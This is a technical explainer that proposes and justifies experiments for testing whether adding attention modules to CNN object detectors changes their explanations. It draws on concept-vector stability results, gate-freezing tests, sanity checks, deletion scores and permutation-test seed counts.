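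The replacement test takes more steps in a detector than in a classifier. In a classifier, only the final layer follows the activations that the test changes. In a detector, the changed activations have to go back into their grid cells and through the neck and head. One then has to record the score of the same candidate box before duplicate removal, because the final list might no longer contain it. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) similarly adapted an earlier concept method to detectors by measuring a concept's effect on each box instead of on the whole image. If the detector has missed an object, they use the unfiltered candidate box that overlaps the object most.

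RDX would also run into memory limits because it compares every item with every other. The team used it on up to 5,000 items. If each cell of a 20 by 20 grid counted as an item, 13 images would exceed that number. With one item per object, 5,000 objects need 25 million distances for each network, and 50,000 need 2.5 billion, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Attention gates alone can make RDX report differences that mean little. Suppose three objects have these activations on a ladder channel and a smoke channel: truck X (3, 0), truck Y (3, 4) and car Z (1, 0). X is 4 from Y and 2 from Z, so Z is its nearer neighbour. Constant gates of 0.9 for the ladder and 0.1 for the smoke shrink these distances to 0.4 and 1.8, so Y becomes nearer. RDX would report a difference, although the next layer could undo the gates exactly.

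RDX has an optional step that reduces this risk. Before comparing the networks, it searches for a linear transformation that makes one network's activations as similar as possible to the other's. Constant channel gates are a linear transformation, so this step can remove their effect. Any remaining difference is more likely to be in the information that the networks encode. RSVC is partly protected because its regression puts all channels on the same scale before using them to predict concepts. A constant gate can still influence which concepts RSVC extracts, since a channel with small activations counts for less in the factorisation.

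### How stable are concepts in detectors?

A difference between two detectors' "leg" concepts is meaningless if the method finds a different concept each time it analyses the same detector. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this repeatability for concept activation vectors, which a linear classifier learns from labelled images. They used three detectors trained on COCO: YOLOv5s, SSD, and Faster R-CNN with a MobileNetV3 backbone.

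The concepts were heads, torsos and legs. To save labelling, the team had an automatic method propose 30 concepts from YOLOv5's responses to people, selected three by eye and kept 100 image fragments of each. They pasted the fragments onto random noise to make the training images. Then they fitted each concept vector 15 times with different starting conditions and calculated

stability = separability × consistency

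Separability is the average F1 score, which is 1 if the vector identifies every image of its concept and no others. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs, which is 1 if they all point in the same direction.

The team compared three versions of the vector. One averages each channel over all positions, another averages over channels and keeps the positions, and the last keeps everything. These are the results for a shallow layer and a middle layer of SSD:

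| Layer | What the vector keeps | Consistency | Separability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Channels | 0.972 | 0.666 | 0.647 |
| Shallow | Positions | 0.549 | 0.413 | 0.227 |
| Shallow | Both | 0.244 | 0.556 | 0.136 |
| Middle | Channels | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.909 |
| Middle | Positions | 0.730 | 0.421 | 0.307 |
| Middle | Both | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.517 |

Vectors that kept only the channels were the most stable overall, including for the other detectors. Vectors that kept only the positions separated the concepts badly, which fits the idea that a mixture of channels encodes a concept. Vectors that kept both often separated the concepts well but pointed in different directions from run to run, probably because they have many parameters and were trained on only 80 images per concept. Stability usually improved little beyond 40 to 60 images.

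In the middle layer of SSD, one can locate "leg" reliably enough to compare how much two detectors use it. In a shallow layer, even the best vector often fails to distinguish legs from heads or torsos. These figures may be optimistic for ordinary photographs, because they come from images of cut-out fragments on noise.

The high consistency scores measure the precision of the method, because the team fitted the vectors repeatedly to one detector without retraining it. They don't show that separately trained detectors learn the same concepts. Comparing the vectors of two detectors by their cosine would be meaningless, because the detectors' channels are in different orders, but one can compare how well each detector separates legs from other concepts.

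Good separability shows that a layer encodes a concept, but the detector may not use it. One can measure this use by combining the concept vector with the gradient of a box's score. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* describes this approach, TCAV, as measuring how sensitive a model's features are to a chosen concept direction. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend smoothing the gradients in shallow layers, where they are less stable. They average the gradients over 50 copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.

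The image classifier EfficientNet-B0 and the Faster R-CNN detector, through its MobileNetV3 backbone, are the two networks in the study that contain squeeze-and-excitation gates. In a deep layer of EfficientNet-B0, the concept vectors that kept only the channels had a stability of 0.885, close to ResNet-50's best value of 0.900. In a deep layer of Faster R-CNN, vectors of this kind had a separability of 0.946. The gates evidently don't prevent stable concept vectors, but it is unclear whether they make the vectors more or less stable, because the team didn't test either network without them.

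### The closest test of attention modules

A literature search found no study that runs L-CRP on the same detector with and without an attention module. Such a study would show directly how adding attention shifts relevance between concepts. The closest experiment it found used image classifiers and a much cruder measure.

In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021) added squeeze-and-excitation, spatial attention or CBAM modules to ResNet18 and trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They also tested each module in a ResNet18 without skip connections, in case the modules and skip connections interacted.

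The paper tests where in the network the classification problem is solved by fitting a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to each layer's activations after training. If accuracy rises from 50% at one layer to 80% at a later one, the layers in between have made the classes easier to separate. The paper abbreviates these logistic regression probes as "LRP", but they are unrelated to layer-wise relevance propagation, which assigns relevance by tracing a decision back through the network.

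The team also measured each layer's saturation, the share of directions in its activation space needed to account for 99% of the variation. If a layer with 512 channels needs 64 directions, its saturation is 12.5%. When saturation is low over several consecutive layers and probe accuracy no longer rises, this indicates that these layers contribute little.

In networks without attention, the position of these unproductive layers depends on the receptive field, which is the area of the image that can influence one position in a layer. It grows with each convolution:

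r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

Here k_l is the width of the filter in layer l, and a stride of 2 halves the resolution. If earlier layers have reduced the resolution by a factor of 4, a 3 by 3 filter adds (3 − 1) × 4 = 8 pixels to the receptive field. Probe accuracy stopped rising at about the layer where each input position's receptive field already covered the whole 32-pixel image. In networks with skip connections, the smallest possible receptive field determined this layer.

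None of the three attention modules moved the point, with or without skip connections. A module could plausibly have moved it forward, because a squeeze-and-excitation gate depends on the whole image and so brings global information to every position long before the receptive field covers the image. Final accuracy varied between modules, but probe accuracy and saturation changed in much the same way from layer to layer. Richter and colleagues conclude that the modules mainly change how a layer extracts features, not how the network distributes the work over its layers.

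This is some evidence that attention does not reorganise the whole network, at least in small classifiers. The evidence is limited because the paper presents the comparison only as curves and reports no repeated training runs for it. The result may also not hold for detectors, which process much larger images and must locate objects as well as classify them.

The probes also can't detect a change in which concepts a network encodes and uses, which is the change that matters most here. Two networks could have identical probe accuracy curves, both reaching 80% at the eighth layer, even if one distinguishes cars from ships by their wheels and the other by the surrounding road or water.

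## How can one test whether a module changed the explanations?

Comparing one detector that has the module with one that lacks it is not enough to separate the five possible sources of change. The parts of a suitable experiment have been published, mostly in work on image classifiers or language models, but no published study appears to have combined them all. To do so, one could train four versions of a detector, several times each, and then alter the gates inside the trained attention models.

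### Four versions of one detector

The unmodified detector should have no attention, which rules out the standard YOLO11 and YOLOv12 but not YOLOv8. Squeeze-and-excitation is the easiest module to test because it has only channel gates. A single module is enough, and the next-to-last stage of the backbone is a good place for it. In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, Hu and colleagues added modules to ResNet-50 one stage at a time. The classifier's error fell from 23.30% to 22.68% with modules in the next-to-last stage, but only to about 23.0% with modules in either of the two stages before it.

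With 256 channels and the usual reduction to 16, the four versions differ as follows, where F is the stack of feature maps that enters the inserted block:

| Version | Output of the block | Extra weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | F | 0 |
| Attention | s × F, with gates s computed from F | 8,192 |
| Constant gate | s × F, with gates s computed from a learned list | 8,448 |
| Convolution | F + W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · F) at every position | 8,192 |

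The constant gate copies the image-independent gates that Huang and colleagues trained in classifiers. It uses the same two-layer network as the attention module, but its input is a list of 256 learned numbers instead of the channel averages. It should also keep the sigmoid, because the choice of activation function affects the error. When Hu and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU, the error rose to 23.47%, higher than with no module.

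The convolution has two weight matrices of the same size, but it adds new features instead of multiplying the old ones. The control without pooling that Hu and colleagues used still multiplies features by gates, so it could serve as a fifth version to test whether pooling over the whole image matters. Their control has as many weights as squeeze-and-excitation but needed 4.27 billion operations per image, compared with 3.87 billion, because it applies the weights at every position instead of once per image.

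All four versions need the same training settings, because changing them can matter as much as adding the module. Hu and colleagues measured an error of 24.80% for plain ResNet-50 with their standard training. Adding squeeze-and-excitation with the same training lowered the error to 23.29%, while training the plain network for longer with slightly softened labels lowered it to 23.30%. Someone who compared these last two networks would conclude that the module did nothing.

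Copying a baseline's accuracy from an earlier paper can misstate how much a module helps. The published error of ResNet-152 was 23.0%, but Hu and colleagues got 22.42% when they trained it themselves. Their version with squeeze-and-excitation reached 21.57%, an improvement of 0.85 points over their own baseline. Measured against the published error, the improvement would have been 1.43 points.

The following comparisons then separate the sources of change:

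| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Two seeds of the same version | Chance |
| Constant gate before and after folding | The explanation method |
| Unmodified and constant gate | Features learned because a gate was present in training |
| Constant gate and attention | The gate's dependence on the image |
| Unmodified and convolution | Features learned because of the extra capacity |
| All detections and only those that both versions make | Changes in which boxes exist |

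The constant gate is useful because one can fold it into the next convolution after training. The folded network has the same architecture as the unmodified detector, so explanation methods treat the two alike. Any difference in their explanations that exceeds the variation between random seeds therefore comes from training. Folding doesn't change the function the network computes, so any difference between its explanations before and after folding comes from the explanation method.

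### Freezing the gates of a trained model

The constant-gate and attention versions may differ because the gates weight features differently from image to image, or because varying the gates during training led the network to learn different features. To separate these causes, one can replace each gate in the trained attention model with its average value over many images and leave everything else unchanged.

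In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each matrix of self-attention weights in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with its average over many texts, then measured performance on six tasks. Replacing all the matrices lowered performance by 8% on average, but replacing half of them usually made little difference. Models that performed better before the replacement lost more performance.

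The result of such a test depends on what replaces the module's output. In recognising names in text, the smaller RoBERTa scored 0.92 with its original attention and 0.89 with the averages, but only 0.57 when Hassid and colleagues set the matrices to zero. From the zeros alone, one might have concluded that the model needs attention weights that vary with the text, when a fixed pattern does nearly as well. Setting every gate to 1 in a detector would cause a similar problem, because the later layers were trained on smaller features.

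A detector may also lose more performance than these language models did. Hassid and colleagues trained a small new classifier on top of each altered model, and it could adapt to the changed features. A detector's head is not retrained, so part of any loss may come merely from features being at a different level from those it was trained on.

The plain average can itself produce an unfamiliar level. Suppose a smoke channel has an activation of 4 and a gate of 0.9 in half of the images, and an activation of 0 and a gate of 0.1 in the other half. The average gate is 0.5, which lowers the channel's output from 3.6 to 2 wherever there is smoke. Yet a constant gate of 0.9 would have reproduced every output exactly, because a gate has no effect on an activation of 0. Weighting each gate by the size of the activation it multiplies gives this value:

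(4 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) / (4 + 0) = 0.9

It is worth trying both averages, since neither requires any training.

Another test is to run the detector on one image with the gates it computed for another. The closest precedent is *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which studies language models whose input has two parts, such as a pair of sentences. Without changing the model, it replaces one part of each example with the corresponding part of five random others, one at a time, and counts how often the prediction changes. In a detector, the image would stay the same and the gates would come from five other images.

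Swapped gates are values the module really produced, whereas an average may never occur. For example, a gate that is always either 0.1 or 0.9 can average 0.5. Comparing swaps from different images is also informative. If gates from other photographs of fire trucks leave a fire truck's detection intact but gates from photographs of pedestrians don't, the gates depend on what is in the scene in a way the detector uses. If gates from any photograph work equally well, their variation hardly matters for this detection.

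For each alteration, one measures the change in accuracy and then explains the same candidate boxes as before. This test uses only one set of weights, so channel 37 remains the same channel throughout and there is no need to match concepts.

Freezing or swapping gates shows what their variation does when the trained detector processes an image, but it can't show what the gates did during training, because those effects are already in the weights. Hassid and colleagues make the same distinction between their test and earlier work that trained models with constant attention from the start. Suppose the gate on a red-paint channel stayed at 0.3 throughout training and slowed the channel's learning, so that the detector came to rely on ladders instead. Freezing the gate at 0.3 would change nothing, although a detector trained without the gate might have relied on paint.

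A large drop in mAP50 is also easy to misread. If freezing the gates lowers mAP50 from 0.70 to 0.60, this detector depends on the gates varying. But the constant-gate version might still reach 0.70, because it has learned features that work without that variation.

The frozen copy of the attention model completes a chain from the attention model to the unmodified detector:

- Attention model and its frozen copy: what the variation of the gates does at inference.
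- Frozen copy and constant-gate version: what the network learned because its gates varied during training.
- Constant-gate version and unmodified detector: what the network learned because it had gates at all.

After folding, the frozen copy, the constant-gate version and the unmodified detector all have the same architecture, so only the comparison between the attention model and its frozen copy depends on how an explanation method handles gates. This holds less well for CBAM, because its average spatial gate can't be folded.

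### Comparing the same detections

All these comparisons should use objects that every model detects. *PIEDet* (Xiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains a detection only if its class is correct and both its confidence and its overlap with the true box exceed 0.5. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

When comparing two models, one should also require their boxes to overlap each other, for example with an IoU of at least 0.7. Suppose one model's box covers the left 55% of a truck and the other's covers the right 55%. Each box has an IoU of 0.55 with the true box, but their IoU with each other is only 0.1, because they share just 10% of the truck. Their explanations would differ even if both models relied on the same features.

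Comparing only the objects that every model detects can exclude many objects. If 20 models each find 90% of the trucks, the share that all of them find is 90% if they all miss the same trucks, but 12% if their misses are independent. The remaining objects are the easy ones, while the module may help mainly with difficult ones. For a truck that only the attention models detect, one can still explain the corresponding candidate box in the unmodified detector, but these cases belong in a separate analysis.

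Two matched boxes can also come from different output grids, in which case their explanations start in different layers. The simplest approach is to record the grid for each box and check whether the results hold for pairs from the same grid.

For each matched object, the explanation should start from the class logit. Grad-CAM should use layers that exist in all four versions. One layer before the inserted block and one after the next convolution are good choices, because neither heatmap then displays the gates directly. Activations before the block can differ between versions only because of training. ODAM, a gradient-based method designed to explain individual detections, is also worth running. When Xiang and colleagues compared explanation methods on dark and hazy photographs, ODAM had better deletion and insertion scores for the class than Grad-CAM on all three datasets.

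For LRP, one chooses a gate rule, such as giving all relevance to the signal, before looking at any results, and then repeats the analysis with relevance split equally between the signal and the gate. A difference between two models that appears under only one rule is weak evidence about the models.

D-RISE is a useful check because it needs no gate rule. Each model should receive the same masks. Andres and colleagues used 5,000 masks per image, made from a 16 by 16 grid in which each cell stayed visible with a probability of 0.25. They compared detections in the masked and original images by box and confidence only, because the standard YOLOv8 software returns just the top class for each box. With that measure, a truck that the detector labels as a bus when the image is masked can still count as the same detection. Reading the class scores from the raw output avoids this.

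Running 20 models on 200 images with 5,000 masks per image requires 20 million detector runs, which take about 11 hours at 2 milliseconds each. On Xiang and colleagues' dark photographs, D-RISE took 38,769 seconds and Grad-CAM took 1,846, so D-RISE was 21 times slower.

Finally, one matches the concepts of each pair of models, for example by predicting each model's concepts from the other's activations, and compares their relevance shares and context scores. A simple distance between two sets of shares, a and b, is

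distance = ½ Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

In the earlier example with wheel, window and road, the distance is ½ × (15 + 0 + 15) = 15 percentage points, which is the share that moved from the road to the wheel. The same formula works for heatmaps if one sets negative values to zero and rescales each heatmap so its values add up to 1. The distance is then 0 for identical heatmaps and 1 for heatmaps that don't overlap.

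### Checking the explanations themselves

Before comparing explanations, one should check that they depend on what the networks learned. The parameter-randomisation test replaces a network's weights with random ones and measures how much the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* applied it to EfficientDet-D0, SSD and Faster R-CNN with four gradient-based methods, randomising the weights step by step from the last layers to the first. The team inspected 15 detections and scored how clearly the heatmaps had changed. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD 5 with every method, while Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two methods and 1 with the other two.

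The outcome thus depended more on the detector than on the method. The proposed experiment would have to include the test on all four versions, since a method could pass on the unmodified detector and fail on the one with attention.

The results for Faster R-CNN also show how a similarity score can mislead. After randomisation, two methods produced a checkerboard pattern. The structural similarity between the old and new heatmaps stayed high because both contained this pattern, even though it had shifted across the image. The paper's figure captions state that Faster R-CNN fails the test, but its text states that all the methods pass. Anyone who repeats the test should look at the heatmaps as well as the similarity score.

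A randomised detector will usually no longer return the truck's box, so one has to explain the same candidate box as before, taken from the detector's output before duplicate removal. One can also randomise only the small network that computes the gates, following the single-layer variant in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If the truck's score and its explanation both stay the same, the gates had little influence on this detection. If the score changes a lot but the explanation doesn't, the method may be missing the module's effect.

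Faithfulness needs its own check in each version. The patch-deletion score by Hesse and colleagues is suitable, but it relies on a classifier's logit, so a detector needs a box score to take the logit's place. One can adapt D-Deletion, a deletion score for detectors by Andres and colleagues. After each deletion, it takes the highest confidence among boxes that have the right class and overlap the original box sufficiently. Using logits instead and including all candidates before duplicate removal gives

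box score = highest logit for the class among candidates with IoU > 0.5 with the original box

Suppose a truck has a logit of 3.0, and deleting the patch with its ladder leaves these candidates:

| Candidate | Truck logit | IoU with the original box |
|---|---|---|
| Same grid cell as before | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Neighbouring cell | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Another truck | 2.9 | 0 |

The box score falls from 3.0 to 1.4, a drop of 1.6. Following only the original cell would give a drop of 2.2, which exaggerates the damage because a neighbouring cell still detects the truck. Without the overlap condition, the drop would be only 0.1, because the other truck would be counted instead.

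The patches also need to suit the size of the object. Dividing a 640-pixel image into 16 patches makes each one 160 pixels wide, so a distant truck could fit into a single patch. A better grid for detection would cover an area twice as wide and twice as high as the object's bounding box and divide it into 8 by 8 patches, with 16 on the object and 48 on its surroundings.

Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on images with missing patches took Hesse and colleagues about seven hours. A new experiment could avoid fine-tuning 20 detectors by deleting random patches from half of the training images from the start of training, in all four versions. Hesse and colleagues place the patches without regard to the image content, because a hole in the shape of an object would reveal what had been there. For a detector, the patches should also vary in size, to resemble those in the later test. If a patch hides an object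 completely, the object's box should be removed from the training labels.

The choice between black and blurred pixels changed the ranking in the wafer-map audit by Jia and colleagues, so one should also repeat the deletion test with another fill, using networks trained with that fill.

### How many seeds are needed?

A permutation test can show whether two versions differ by more than chance. One computes the distance between the explanations of every pair of trained models, averaged over all matched objects, and then calculates

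T = average distance between versions − average distance within versions

If the module makes no difference, the labels "attention" and "unmodified" are arbitrary, and shuffling them among the models should often give a test statistic T as large as the real one. The p-value is the fraction of all possible splits of the models into the two groups, including the real split, that give a T at least as large as the real one.

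For example, three unmodified detectors might give the ladder 20%, 22% and 25% of the relevance, and three with attention 30%, 33% and 34%. If the distance between two models is the difference between their shares, the average distance is 10 points between the versions and 3 points within them, so T = 7. No other split of the six models into two groups of three gives such a large value. But there are only 10 such splits, so p = 1/10 = 0.1, and even a perfect separation isn't significant at the usual level of 0.05.

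With n seeds per version, the number of distinct splits is

½ × (2n)! / (n!)²

The factor of ½ is there because exchanging the names of the two groups leaves all the distances unchanged. This limits the p-value as follows:

| Seeds per version | Distinct splits | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

If the hypothesis has a direction, such as that attention moves the heatmap onto the object, swapping the groups changes the result, so five seeds per group give 252 distinct arrangements instead of 126. A distance has no direction, so a test that uses one still has only 126.

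Using more images makes the measured distance between two models more precise, but it doesn't show how much a third model would differ, or add ways to split the models in a permutation test. Jia and colleagues trained three networks per family, so a permutation test on the distances between two of their families couldn't give a p-value below 0.1, however many wafer maps they used.

Four seeds per version are enough for a single comparison but not for several. Comparing the unmodified detector with each of the other three versions takes three tests, and a simple correction divides the threshold by three, to 0.05/3 = 0.017. Reaching that threshold takes at least five seeds per version, so the proposal requires at least 20 training runs. Five seeds would also be enough to test all six pairs of versions, because the lowest possible p is 0.0079 and the corrected threshold would be 0.05/6 = 0.0083.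 One should also choose the main distance measure in advance, because trying many measures and reporting the best has the same effect as running many tests.

Each of the 20 runs should have its own seed. If the four versions had the same starting weights wherever they share layers, the models would form matched sets, and the test could exchange labels only within a matched pair. Five pairs give 2⁵/2 = 16 distinct splits, so p couldn't fall below 0.06. The runs also shouldn't all start from one set of pretrained weights, because they would then vary only in what happens after pretraining, and the distances between seeds would understate how much runs differ by chance.

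A low p-value doesn't mean the difference is large. Average distances of 0.20 between versions and 0.19 within them could be statistically significant but would hardly matter to someone reading the heatmaps. Studies should also report the average distance within each version separately, because a module might mainly make the explanations vary more from seed to seed.

### What each pattern of results would mean

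The table applies only if the explanations passed the sanity check and were about equally faithful in all versions. "Differs" means that the difference between versions is larger than the difference between training runs that vary only in their random seed.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Attention doesn't differ from unmodified | No detectable effect of the module on the explanations |
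| The difference disappears when only matched objects count | The module changed which objects the detector finds |
| The difference appears under only one gate rule, and D-RISE finds none | The explanation method probably produced it |
| Convolution differs from unmodified in the same way as attention | Extra capacity is enough to explain the change |
| Constant gate differs from unmodified in the same way as attention, and freezing changes little | Having gates during training changed the features, and their dependence on the image wasn't needed |
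| Only attention differs, and freezing its gates removes the difference | The gates reweight shared features for each image |
| Only attention differs, and freezing its gates changes little | Training with varying gates led to different features |
| Relevance shares differ, but each model's concepts are predictable from the other's activations | The detectors encode similar concepts and use them differently |
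| The attention models have an important concept that can't be predicted from any unmodified model | The module probably led the detector to learn a new concept |

Several of these patterns can occur together. For example, the average heatmap distance between two unmodified detectors might be 0.19, while the distance from the unmodified detectors is 0.20 for the constant-gate version, 0.24 for the attention models with frozen gates and 0.30 for the intact attention models. Freezing the gates would then reduce the excess over chance from 0.11 to 0.05, so more than half of the change would come from what the gates do at inference. If the permutation test confirms the remaining 0.05, it would suggest that the attention models learned different features. These features would come from training with gates that vary rather than from merely having gates, because the constant-gate version stays close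 to chance.

If no difference appears, the module may still have an effect too small to detect with five seeds. One can estimate the smallest detectable effect by adding a known change to one group's explanations, such as moving 5% of the relevance from the road to the wheel, and increasing the change until the test detects it. If the test detects a 10% shift but not a 5% shift, the experiment can rule out large changes in what the detector uses, but not small ones.
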